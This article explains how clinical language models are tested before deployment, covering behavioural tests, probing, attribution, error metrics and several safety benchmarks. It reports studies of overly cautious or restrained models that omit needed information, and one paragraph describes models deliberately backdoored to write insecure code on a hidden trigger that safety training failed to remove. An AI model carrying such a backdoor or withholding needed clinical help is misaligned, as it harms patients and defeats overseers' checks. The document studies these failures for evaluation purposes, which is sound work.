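# Testing the safety of clinical language models before deployment: behavioural tests, probing, attribution, and how to combine their results

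## What is tested before deployment, and the three kinds of test

A clinical language model is a large language model used for a medical task. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write one word or word-piece at a time. Some developers train these models specially for medicine, but many that patients and clinicians consult are general-purpose. Before anyone relies on a model for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), diagnosis or advice, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. Three kinds of test provide evidence for that decision. In a behavioural test, the tester judges the model only by its outputs on chosen cases. In probing, researchers look for information in the model's internal state. In attribution, they trace an answer to the parts of the patient's record, or of the model, that contributed to it.

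Language models have many medical uses besides answering questions. In *Large language models in healthcare*, Ferreira and Rosa (2026) searched the literature from January 2019 to April 2026 and sorted the 78 studies they kept into five uses: support for clinical decisions (27 studies), writing and summarising clinical notes (21), communication with patients (20), biomedical research (6) and administration (4).

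OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions and cites published research, is the most widely used product among clinicians in the United States. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* adds that about 70% of surgeons' queries were about non-surgical topics. Doctors are presumably less likely to notice a wrong answer outside their own field. OpenEvidence supplied the study's data and employs three of its co-authors.

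Patients mostly use general chatbots. In July 2026 OpenAI began letting adults in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users* reports a finding by the health-policy organisation KFF that 29% of American adults use AI for medical questions, up from 17% two years earlier.

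A medical label on a product is no guide to its quality. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* describes a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which the general-purpose models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could outperform OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence replied that clinical tools cannot be judged by such benchmarks. It also accused the researchers of a conflict of interest and of neglecting contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training text and inflate its score.

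### The model and the system around it

Each of these products contains more than a model. The deployed system consists of the model, its prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's words), its retrieval (the search that fetches records or articles), its filters, its interface and its users.

The model and the product around it can change independently. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same health question may get replies from different models, since free accounts use GPT-5.5 Instant and paid accounts use GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the arrangement in January 2026, when connected records belonged to a dedicated health space. OpenAI then found that more than 70% of its early users' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, and in July it allowed the chatbot to use those records in any conversation, with the user's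 permission. A tester who had checked only the January arrangement would have no results for a dinner-planning chat in which a food allergy matters. The records can also be wrong. OpenAI warns that a connected list may include a drug the patient has stopped taking, and a model that reasons correctly from that list can still give wrong advice.

Users are the part of the system that testers most often leave out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised experiment in which members of the public assessed medical cases with or without a language model to consult. The models did the task well alone, but people who used them judged urgency no better than the control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. This was partly because users gave the models incomplete information, and partly because they chose badly among the models' possible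 answers, which averaged 2.21 per conversation. The researchers also tried two common ways of testing medical ability and concluded that neither reflects these difficulties. A good score for the model alone is therefore evidence about only one component of the system that patients will use.

### Who tests, and with what access

A model's developer tests it first and sees the most, including live traffic after release, which nobody else sees. OpenAI scores its models on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with physician-written rubrics, or lists of what a good reply should contain. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another test, in which physicians with unlimited time and internet access but no AI wrote replies to representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians compared human and model replies, 3,500 in all, and rated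 those of GPT-5.5 Instant higher. These are a company's results about its own product, and the panel only read the replies, so the test could not have caught the failures of communication just described.

A hospital that buys a product can usually only send in cases and read the answers, as any customer can, but it can use its own past cases, whose outcomes are known. A regulator, where approval rules apply at all, works largely from documents that the manufacturer submits. Outside researchers mostly have the same access as a hospital but lack its records. Of the 78 studies in the review by Ferreira and Rosa, 49 tested proprietary models through a commercial interface, and only 9 examined a model used in real clinical care.

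The level of access determines what a tester can find out. A tester who sees only the text of the replies can run behavioural tests. Some interfaces also return answer probabilities, the numbers from which the model picks each next word. With these, a tester can distinguish a model that gave "call an ambulance" a probability of 0.97 from one that gave it 0.52, even though the two replies read the same. A tester with full access has the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and can run it on their own machines.

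Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, show what researchers can do with access to a model's weights. They recorded the internal states of five openly available models, including MedGemma-27B, which Google adapted for medicine, on prompts about ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. They also removed layers one at a time and measured how much the answers deteriorated. Nobody outside the developer can do this to a closed product. For many of the systems that hospitals and patients use, independent evidence about internal workings therefore has to come from a different model, and researchers have to assume that it applies to the product.

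### One message, three kinds of test

Imagine that a patient types this into a health chatbot:

> I'm 61 and I've had heartburn since lunch. Antacids aren't helping. My jaw aches as well, probably from grinding my teeth, and I went all clammy carrying the shopping in. Is there anything stronger I can get from the pharmacy?

She wants a better antacid. She may be having a heart attack, and the right reply tells her to call an ambulance.

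The behavioural tester sends the message and checks what the reply recommends. This takes little effort, needs no special access and tests the advice itself, which is what matters to the patient. It doesn't show why the model gave that advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give identical answers on a test, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases. One model might recommend the ambulance because of the combination of symptoms, another because the word "clammy" appears mostly in exam questions about heart attacks. The second model will fail a patient who writes that she "came over all sweaty".

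Suppose now that the chatbot recommends a stronger antacid. A researcher with access to the model's weights can use probing to test whether its internal state just after processing the message differed recognisably from its state after ordinary heartburn messages. If a simple classifier can identify emergencies from the internal state, the information is decodable, though the model may not have used it. The result still matters to a developer, because a model that represented the emergency but did not act on it in its reply would need a different fix from one that never represented it.

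Researchers use attribution to find out which words influenced the model's answer. One simple method is to delete a phrase, run the model again and record the change. Suppose the model gives emergency advice a probability of 0.35 on the full message, 0.20 without the aching jaw, and 0.60 without "probably from grinding my teeth" (these numbers are invented). Mentioning the jaw pain raised the probability of the right answer by 0.15, while the patient's innocent explanation lowered it by 0.25. Researchers can also measure the influence of components inside the model. The results need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of one prediction, and that researchers have shown some methods to be insensitive to the model's parameters.

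### Activations, probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each word position. Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. Activations can reflect medically relevant distinctions that nobody programmed in. When Marinescu and colleagues gave this model prompts about people of different ages, the activations at layer 37 changed gradually with age except for a jump between 17 and 18, which probably marks the line between teenagers and adults.

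A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. To build one for emergencies, the researcher runs several hundred messages through the model, saves the activation *h* for each, and has physicians label each message as an emergency or not. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

*w* is a list of learned weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, so *p* can be read as a probability of "emergency". The researcher then checks the probe on messages it has not seen. Training the probe does not change the language model.

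To train a probe one must know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for cases where one does not. It is a second, smaller network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of that direction in the current activation, and training pushes almost all the *f* values to zero. The components are called features. People try to interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. If it is active on descriptions of chest pain and little else, they might label it "cardiac symptoms". The label is a human guess, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

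Steering tests for such a causal part. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction found with a probe or a sparse autoencoder and α sets the size of the change, and checks whether the reply changes. If adding the "emergency" direction makes the model recommend an ambulance instead of an antacid, that direction can at least influence the output. Activation patching is a related technique in which the researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Marinescu and colleagues did this with pairs of prompts whose correct answers differed (angina and pneumonia, for example) and scored each layer from 0 (no effect) to 1 (answer fully restored).

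### Counting the errors

Behavioural results and probe results are scored with the same few measures. In an invented test of 1,000 messages, for example, physicians have judged 100 to be emergencies.

| Physicians' judgement | Model recommends emergency care | Model recommends less urgent care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not an emergency | 180 | 720 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that the model catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. The 10 missed emergencies are cases of under-triage, in which the model recommended less urgent care than the case required. The 180 false alarms are cases of over-triage. On a scale with more steps (ambulance, same-day appointment, routine appointment, care at home), any recommendation below the right step counts as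 under-triage, though some of these errors do far more harm than others.

Readers regularly misinterpret such a table because they overlook the denominator or the mix of cases. The same 10 misses are 10% of emergencies and 1% of all messages, so a reported under-triage rate of 1% could be a share of either. The mix of cases affects how many alarms are genuine. In this test, a third are (90 of 270). If emergencies made up 1% of messages, as they might in an ordinary health chatbot, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 90 genuine alarms and 1,980 false ones per 10,000 messages, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be genuine.

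Unlike sensitivity and specificity, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold the tester sets for raising an alarm. It is used with graded scores, such as an answer probability or the output of a probe, and equals the probability that a random emergency scores above a random non-emergency. For example, if three emergencies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-emergencies score 0.6 and 0.2, the emergency scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

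A system can have a high AUROC and still behave dangerously. If every emergency scored 0.3 and every harmless case 0.1, the AUROC would be 1, but a system that raised the alarm only above 0.5 would miss every emergency. A probe's AUROC is even weaker evidence of safe behaviour, because the score comes from the researcher's classifier and the model's reply may not depend on it at all. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to write insecure code when a hidden trigger appeared. Probes detected the active trigger with an AUROC above 0.99, but standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour.

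### What a clean test run allows

Suppose a model faces 300 emergencies and gets every one right. The failure rate in the sample is zero, but the true rate need not be. If the model fails on a proportion *p* of such cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

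(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The bound is about 1% with 300 clean cases and about 10% with 30. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Even a low failure rate can affect many people. Each week, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If one in a thousand of them were describing an emergency (a guess, for illustration), a 1% failure rate would mean 3,000 mishandled emergencies a week.

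The *n* in the rule is often smaller than the number of test messages. It counts only cases in which the failure could have occurred, so the test in the table has 1,000 messages but an *n* of 100 for missed emergencies. The cases must also be independent. Three hundred messages made by rewording 30 patient stories ten times each carry much less information than 300 separate stories, and if the model handles all versions of a story alike, the bound should be close to 10%. Running one message many times has the same drawback.

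The bound also applies only to the population the cases came from. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that testers have taken most of their cases from exams or made them up. Their own blinded evaluation used 620 real questions that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence. If a type of error could occur on any of those questions but appeared in none of the 620 answers, the rule would put its rate below about 0.5% for similar questions from physicians. It would give no bound for questions from patients, such as a 61-year-old asking about antacids.

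## Safety is not the same as accuracy

An upper bound on the failure rate means little until the tester has defined failure. An accuracy test counts every wrong answer equally, so a slightly outdated cholesterol target lowers the score as much as a missed heart attack.

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two models for 100,000 consultations (the figures are invented). Model A is right in 92% of them and makes a severe error, one that could kill or permanently injure the patient, in 1%. Model B is right in 88% and makes a severe error in 0.1%. Model A therefore makes 8,000 errors, of which 1,000 are severe, while model B makes 12,000, of which 100 are severe. If the hospital compared only accuracy, it would choose model A and get 900 more severe errors than with model B.

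Model B isn't automatically the better choice, because it also makes 4,900 more of the lesser errors, and those can do harm too. If each lesser error counts as 1 and each severe error as *w*, the totals are

Model A: 7,000 + 1,000*w*

Model B: 11,900 + 100*w*

These are equal when *w* = 4,900/900, or about 5.4. The hospital should prefer model B if it considers a severe error more than 5.4 times as bad as a lesser one.

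### Severity, omission and excessive caution

Researchers who build safety tests have to choose how to weight harms of different severity, and their choices vary widely. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had physicians grade possible harms using World Health Organization definitions. In the current version of their benchmark, a mild harm counts as 1, a moderate harm as 8 and a severe harm as 24. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, weighted each scoring criterion from 1 (such as for reversible harm) to 5 (for an immediate threat to life).

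These choices can change which model has the lower harm total. Under Wu and colleagues' weights, model B has the lower total if all the lesser errors are mild (14,300 against 31,000), but model A does if they are all moderate (80,000 against 97,600). With a ratio of 5 to 1, the largest in Wang and colleagues' scheme, model A has the lower total (12,000 against 12,400). Wu and colleagues chose their weights by searching for values at which small changes hardly altered the ranking of models. This keeps the ranking stable, but it doesn't establish whether 24 mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. If testers publish the number of errors at each level of severity, a hospital can apply its own weights.

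A model can cause harm by recommending something dangerous, which is an error of commission, or by failing to recommend something the patient needs, such as a critical test, which is an error of omission. The NOHARM benchmark includes a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted dangerously to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an error of commission by advising a slower infusion after protective drugs. Omissions are easy to overlook because every sentence in the reply may be true. For example, a reply to the 61-year-old with heartburn could describe antacids accurately without mentioning an ambulance.

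A tester who counts only missed emergencies will give a perfect score to a model that sends everyone to hospital. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, list the costs of such over-triage as anxiety, unnecessary emergency visits and pressure on health services. They regard under-triage as the more dangerous error, since it can harm the patient directly. One can put the trade-off as a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has an emergency, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of an unnecessary emergency visit. Sending the patient to hospital is the better choice when

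*p* · *M* > (1 − *p*) · *F*, that is, when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed emergency is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold for sending a patient in is 2%. Sending in a patient with a 3% risk is therefore sensible, although the visit will usually turn out to be unnecessary. Ignoring over-triage means setting *F*, the harm of an unnecessary visit, to zero, which makes the threshold zero too.

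An overly cautious model can also say too little. *IatroBench* (2026) is a benchmark that scores clinical replies from 0 to 4 for the harm done by what they leave out. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 over ten time-critical scenarios but 1.8 over nine on harm reduction, the practice of making a risky behaviour less dangerous for someone who is going to continue it. In one of those nine, it scored the maximum of 4, while Claude Opus scored 1. One would expect this pattern from a model that becomes guarded on sensitive subjects, but the score doesn't show why the information was missing.

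### Severe harm in 100 real consultations

Wu and colleagues selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient. For each case they listed plausible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each of the 4,249 actions. A model made an error of commission if it recommended an inappropriate action and an error of omission if it left out an appropriate one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe, so the severe-harm figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

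The first test covered 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors. Part of this share comes from how the cases are built, since a program that picked actions at random would also have made mostly omissions (63.9% of its severe errors). The models' share was almost 13 percentage points higher than that.

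The benchmark now contains each case in its original form and in ten altered versions, for 1,100 tasks in all. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), the revised study covered 20 language models and four clinical tools with retrieval. It found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, with omissions making up more than 80% of severe errors. The same paper cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of four models' replies to 222 patient questions were unsafe. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues counted cases with at least one severe error, while Draelos and colleagues counted unsafe replies. Wu and colleagues treat the original case as the unit when they calculate their margins of error, because the versions of one case aren't independent.

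For comparison, they scored an imaginary adviser that only ever reassured the patient. It made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any of the 31 models, so a hospital that rejects an imperfect model should also consider what its patients will get instead. However, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini made more severe errors in total, about 40 each compared with the adviser's 29, because they made more than one in some cases.

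The main safety score hides this kind of clustering. For each case, Wu and colleagues add up the weighted harms, cap the total *H* at the weight of one severe error, *w*ₛ, and compute

safety = 1 − *H* / *w*ₛ

With weights of 1 for a mild error, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one, one moderate error and four mild ones give *H* = 12 and a score of 0.5. The score is 0 whether there is one severe error or five. By this measure, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than ten internists who worked without AI on 30 of the cases, and the internists scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models.

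Wu and colleagues also found that models were safest at middling levels of restraint. They define restraint as the share of clearly appropriate recommendations among those that were either clearly appropriate or merely debatable. The most restrained model, o3 mini, was also the least complete, recommending every highly appropriate action in only 28% of cases. When the researchers prompted models to be less restrained, GPT-5, which had started out restrained, became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended freely, became less safe. A developer who adds a general instruction to "be cautious" may therefore make a model less safe.

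All of these rates apply to outpatients with puzzling but mostly non-urgent problems. Wu and colleagues warn against treating them as rates of harm in practice.

### Separate scores for safety and effectiveness

Wang and colleagues divided their benchmark into 17 safety criteria and 13 effectiveness criteria. The safety criteria include recognising life-threatening symptoms, avoiding lethal drug interactions and assessing suicide risk. The effectiveness criteria include correct diagnosis of common diseases, adherence to guidelines and sensible follow-up. Thirty-two specialists revised 2,069 open-ended questions across 26 clinical departments and wrote the standards for marking the answers.

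Six models averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, and their scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. The difference between the two averages is hard to interpret because the safety criteria rely more on all-or-nothing marking, which tends to lower scores, and the two sets of questions may not be equally hard. The drop in high-risk scenarios is more worrying because errors do the most damage there.

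MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, ranked first for safety with a score of 0.912, 19.8 points ahead of the next model. Medlinker, which employs the study's first author, makes MedGPT. The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models tested, as an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers). A hospital should want an independent replication before it relies on that ranking.

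### Thirty-four models under six conditions

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, varied the system around the model and measured what happened to both accuracy and safety. They call their method SaFE-Scale and their test set RadSaFE-200. It consists of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form, with 865 answer options. Before any model saw the questions, a radiologist gave every option three yes-or-no labels:

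- high-risk, if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement (289 options)
- unsafe, a stricter label for options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation (85 options)
- contradiction, if it conflicts with a short written explanation of the right answer (342 options)

A fourth measure, dangerous overconfidence, covers wrong answers that are high-risk or unsafe and that the model gives consistently when asked the same question repeatedly (a stability score of at least 0.80).

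The researchers ran 34 openly available models under six conditions. In the closed-book condition, a model received only the question and the options. In the clean-evidence condition, it also received the radiologist's explanation of the right answer. The conflicting-evidence condition added one distracting sentence to that explanation. The other three conditions used material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference: passages from a single search, a report compiled through several rounds of search and reasoning, and as many passages as would fit in the model's input.

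| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk error | Unsafe answer | Contradiction | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 1.8% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Conflicting evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 1.9% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
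| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 2.0% | 11.6% | 6.0% |

Accuracy and safety diverge most clearly in the comparison of single-step and multi-step search. Multi-step search raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but it also raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3 points, which a team checking only accuracy would have missed. On 200 questions, that is between one and two extra high-risk errors and four or five extra cases of dangerous overconfidence per model.

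A user could not have relied on a model's consistency to spot dangerous answers. In the closed-book condition, the average stability score was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. Taking a majority vote of three models did not solve the problem either, because the models often made the same mistake. On one question, all 34 models were wrong, and 33 chose a high-risk option.

Wind and colleagues also found that deployment condition accounted for 43% of the variance in accuracy, 45% in high-risk error and 38% in dangerous overconfidence, while model family (Llama, Qwen and so on) accounted for 9%, 8% and 17%, respectively. They conclude that safety depends more on the deployment than on the model.

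Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. In two of the six conditions, the models received an explanation written by someone who knew the answer, which no real product can supply, and those conditions produced by far the largest changes. Family is also a crude stand-in for the choice of model, since the 34 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (learned weights) and one family can contain both small and large models. Condition, family and their interaction leave 43% of the variance in high-risk error unexplained, and this includes differences between models of the same family. The results do support the more modest claim that a hospital can't carry over safety figures from one retrieval set-up to another.

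The labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist, who did not see the original labels, agreed with the high-risk label on only 59.8% of options, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The second radiologist tended to call more options high-risk. The comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the rates, because the same labels apply in every row of the table.

### What clinicians prefer

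Developers often rank models by showing people two replies and asking which is better. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues examined whether clinicians' preferences could stand in for a safety rating. They used MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare two replies without knowing which models wrote them, and score each reply from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A negative score means the content is unsafe, misleading or inadequate. From 18,685 comparisons of 13 models by 736 clinicians, they concluded that models clinicians often preferred could still have high failure rates.

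*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 26,804 comparisons and gave figures for individual models. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, received a negative score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, the highest rate of the twelve models listed. Llama 3.3-70B, which ranked second from last in preference, had a rate of 6.8%. A chart in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the figures in the main table yield about −0.06, which is almost no correlation. Even that figure is weak evidence, because different models answered different questions. Only some had to interpret images of electrocardiograms, a task on which 89.9% of replies failed for accuracy or harmlessness.

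Comparisons in which one clinician judged two replies to the same question avoid this problem. In 5,168 such pairs, clinicians rarely preferred the reply they had rated as more harmful (4.0%) or less accurate (2.1%). They preferred the safer reply in 54% of pairs and rated the two equally harmless in 42%. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that 46% of votes therefore carried no positive signal about harmlessness. But a tie does not contradict the clinician's preference, and both replies may have been harmless in many of the ties. A more serious problem is that preferences are relative. A dangerous reply can be preferred because the other one was worse, or because both were equally dangerous and one was easier to read.

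The researchers also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They treat the first three as surface features. This is debatable for completeness, because most of the severe errors in the study by Wu and colleagues were omissions. A clinician who prefers the more complete reply may be judging its safety.

### Do accuracy and safety rise together?

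One could object that all this separate measurement is unnecessary, because models that know more medicine also do less harm. The data from these studies support the objection to a considerable extent. Xiao and colleagues put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots, and physicians judged the replies without knowing their source:

| Model | Clinically acceptable | Major safety error | Under-triage, high-risk questions |
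|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% |

The order is the same in every column. Some of this agreement follows from the definition, since a reply had to be safe to count as acceptable. In the MOOVE data, where clinicians scored accuracy and harmlessness separately, the two failure rates correlate at about 0.73 across the twelve models. The uneven mix of questions may have inflated that figure.

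Even the results of Wind and colleagues fit the objection better than their title suggests. Across the six conditions, the correlation between accuracy and high-risk error is about −0.99. High-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of wrong answers in every condition, so the large safety gains came almost entirely from models making fewer mistakes of any kind. Wind and colleagues also stress that the distracting sentence raised high-risk errors by about a third while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but that fall means 27% more wrong answers.

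Performance on public benchmarks is a weaker guide to safety. Wu and colleagues found that their safety scores had correlations of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where members of the public vote for the better of two replies. Each benchmark therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety scores (the square of the correlation). MedQA, a test of medical knowledge in the style of licensing exams, had no statistically significant correlation with safety.

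A correlation across a wide range of models is also little help to a hospital, which usually has to choose between a few good ones. Two versions of Llama 3.3-70B in the MOOVE data had no accuracy failures. The standard version had a harmlessness failure rate of 6.8%, while Meditron, a version adapted for medicine, had a rate of 14.8%. Their accuracy scores have wide margins of error, so the two may not be equally accurate, but a buyer who looked only at accuracy failures would have had no reason to prefer either one.

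Accuracy is much easier to measure than safety, which helps explain why testers rely on it. On a test of 200 questions, model A would on average give 184 correct answers and make two severe errors, while model B would give 176 correct answers and make 0.2 severe errors. Model A would have a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of making no severe errors, in which case it would probably look more accurate than model B and at least as safe. Testers can improve their chances of catching such errors by including a larger share of dangerous cases than occurs in ordinary use. Xiao and colleagues did this by making a third of their questions emergencies. To estimate how often a model would fail in ordinary use, testers then have to weight the results by how common each kind of case is among the people who will use it.

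## Behavioural tests that change one thing in the case

A tester needs a reference answer to mark a reply right or wrong, and physicians often disagree about what it should be, as the two radiologists in the study by Wind and colleagues did. A counterfactual edit avoids much of this problem. The tester changes one element of a case, keeps the rest fixed, and compares the model's answers to the two versions. Physicians who can't agree whether the 61-year-old with heartburn needs an ambulance or a same-day appointment may still agree that her income shouldn't affect the advice, and that the advice shouldn't become less urgent if she adds that she is short of breath.

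*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to software engineering and to CheckList, a 2020 method that adapted it to programs that process language. CheckList distinguishes three kinds of test. An invariance test requires the answer to stay the same. For example, a patient should get the same advice whether she went clammy while carrying shopping or laundry. A directional test requires the answer to move in a given direction, or at least not in the opposite one. If she adds that the pain has spread to her left arm, the probability the model gives to emergency care should rise. A minimum functionality test uses cases so simple that any acceptable model should get them right, such as "I have crushing chest pain and I can't breathe."

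Invariance and directional tests can't replace tests that compare the model's advice with a reference answer, because a model can be consistent and wrong. A model that recommends a stronger antacid to everyone passes every invariance test, since its advice never changes. If adding arm pain to the case raises the probability of emergency advice from 0.02 to 0.04, the model passes the directional test but still sends the patient to the pharmacy.

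### Flip rate and its noise floor

The flip rate is the share of cases whose answer changes after an edit. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can also change when the tester has edited nothing. To measure this, the tester runs the unedited cases twice. The share of answers that differ between the two runs is the noise floor. If 7% of answers change after an edit and 5% change on an unedited rerun, the tester can attribute only about 2 percentage points to the edit.

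Subtraction is a slight simplification. Suppose there are two possible answers, the edit changes the model's usual answer in a share *e* of cases, and random variation independently reverses the result of a comparison in a share *f*. When both happen in the same case, they cancel out. The observed flip rate *o* is therefore

*o* = *e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, which gives *e* = (*o* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

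With *o* = 0.07 and *f* = 0.05, *e* is about 2.2%. With 1,000 cases in each comparison, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 4%.

The direction of the changes can show an effect that the flip rate does not. On plain reruns, changes from "urgent" to "not urgent" should be about as common as changes the other way, because nothing distinguishes the first run from the second. Suppose that after an edit, 60 answers in 1,000 change from "urgent" to "not urgent" and 10 change the other way. The flip rate is still 7%, but random variation would almost never produce such an imbalance.

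Any change of wording can alter a model's answers, as can a change in the answer format, and reruns don't control for these effects. A tester who adds "the patient is unemployed" should therefore also try a placebo edit, such as "the patient is left-handed". If both edits change 7% of answers, unemployment probably isn't the reason.

Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, ran a directional test on 20 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair differed in one clinical variable, and the researchers decided beforehand how the advice should change. GPT-5.2 Instant responded inconsistently in 6 of the 20 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The researchers did no reruns, so some of the six inconsistencies might be random variation rather than effects of the changed variable, though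 a missed emergency is equally dangerous to the patient in either case.

The same study also tested a larger change by giving the model each of 24 cases with warning signs, such as a suspected joint infection, under three different prompts. The model failed to recommend timely urgent care in 10 cases when told to answer a patient, in 6 when told to assist a general physician and in 3 when told to assist an orthopaedic surgeon. The prompts also differed in several other instructions, so the audience may not fully explain these results. The tests date from January 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced that model in ChatGPT.

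### Vital signs in intensive-care notes

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues built their test from 1,001 real notes on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, after removing everything staff had written about the stay itself. Eight models then predicted from the remaining text whether each patient would die in hospital and which of four bands the length of stay would fall into. The researchers changed one variable at a time, either a demographic attribute (age, gender or ethnicity) or one of six vital signs, and produced 166,731 edits. One edit raised a heart rate from 94 to 120. They also made a template version of each note that listed only the demographics and vital signs.

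The directional test rates each vital sign on a scale from −2 (very low) through 0 (normal) to +2 (very high). An edit that moves a value further from normal should raise the predicted risk of death and the predicted length of stay. If a model's predictions changed at random, they would move in the expected direction at most about half the time.

| Prediction and type of note | Accuracy | Flip rate | Moved in the expected direction |
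|---|---|---|---|
| Death, full note | 62% | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death, template | 84% | 21.9% | 87.9% |
| Length of stay, full note | 29% | 3.4% | 65.2% |
| Length of stay, template | 26% | 29.0% | 81.0% |

These are averages over the eight models. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, so random word choice should add little to the flip rates.

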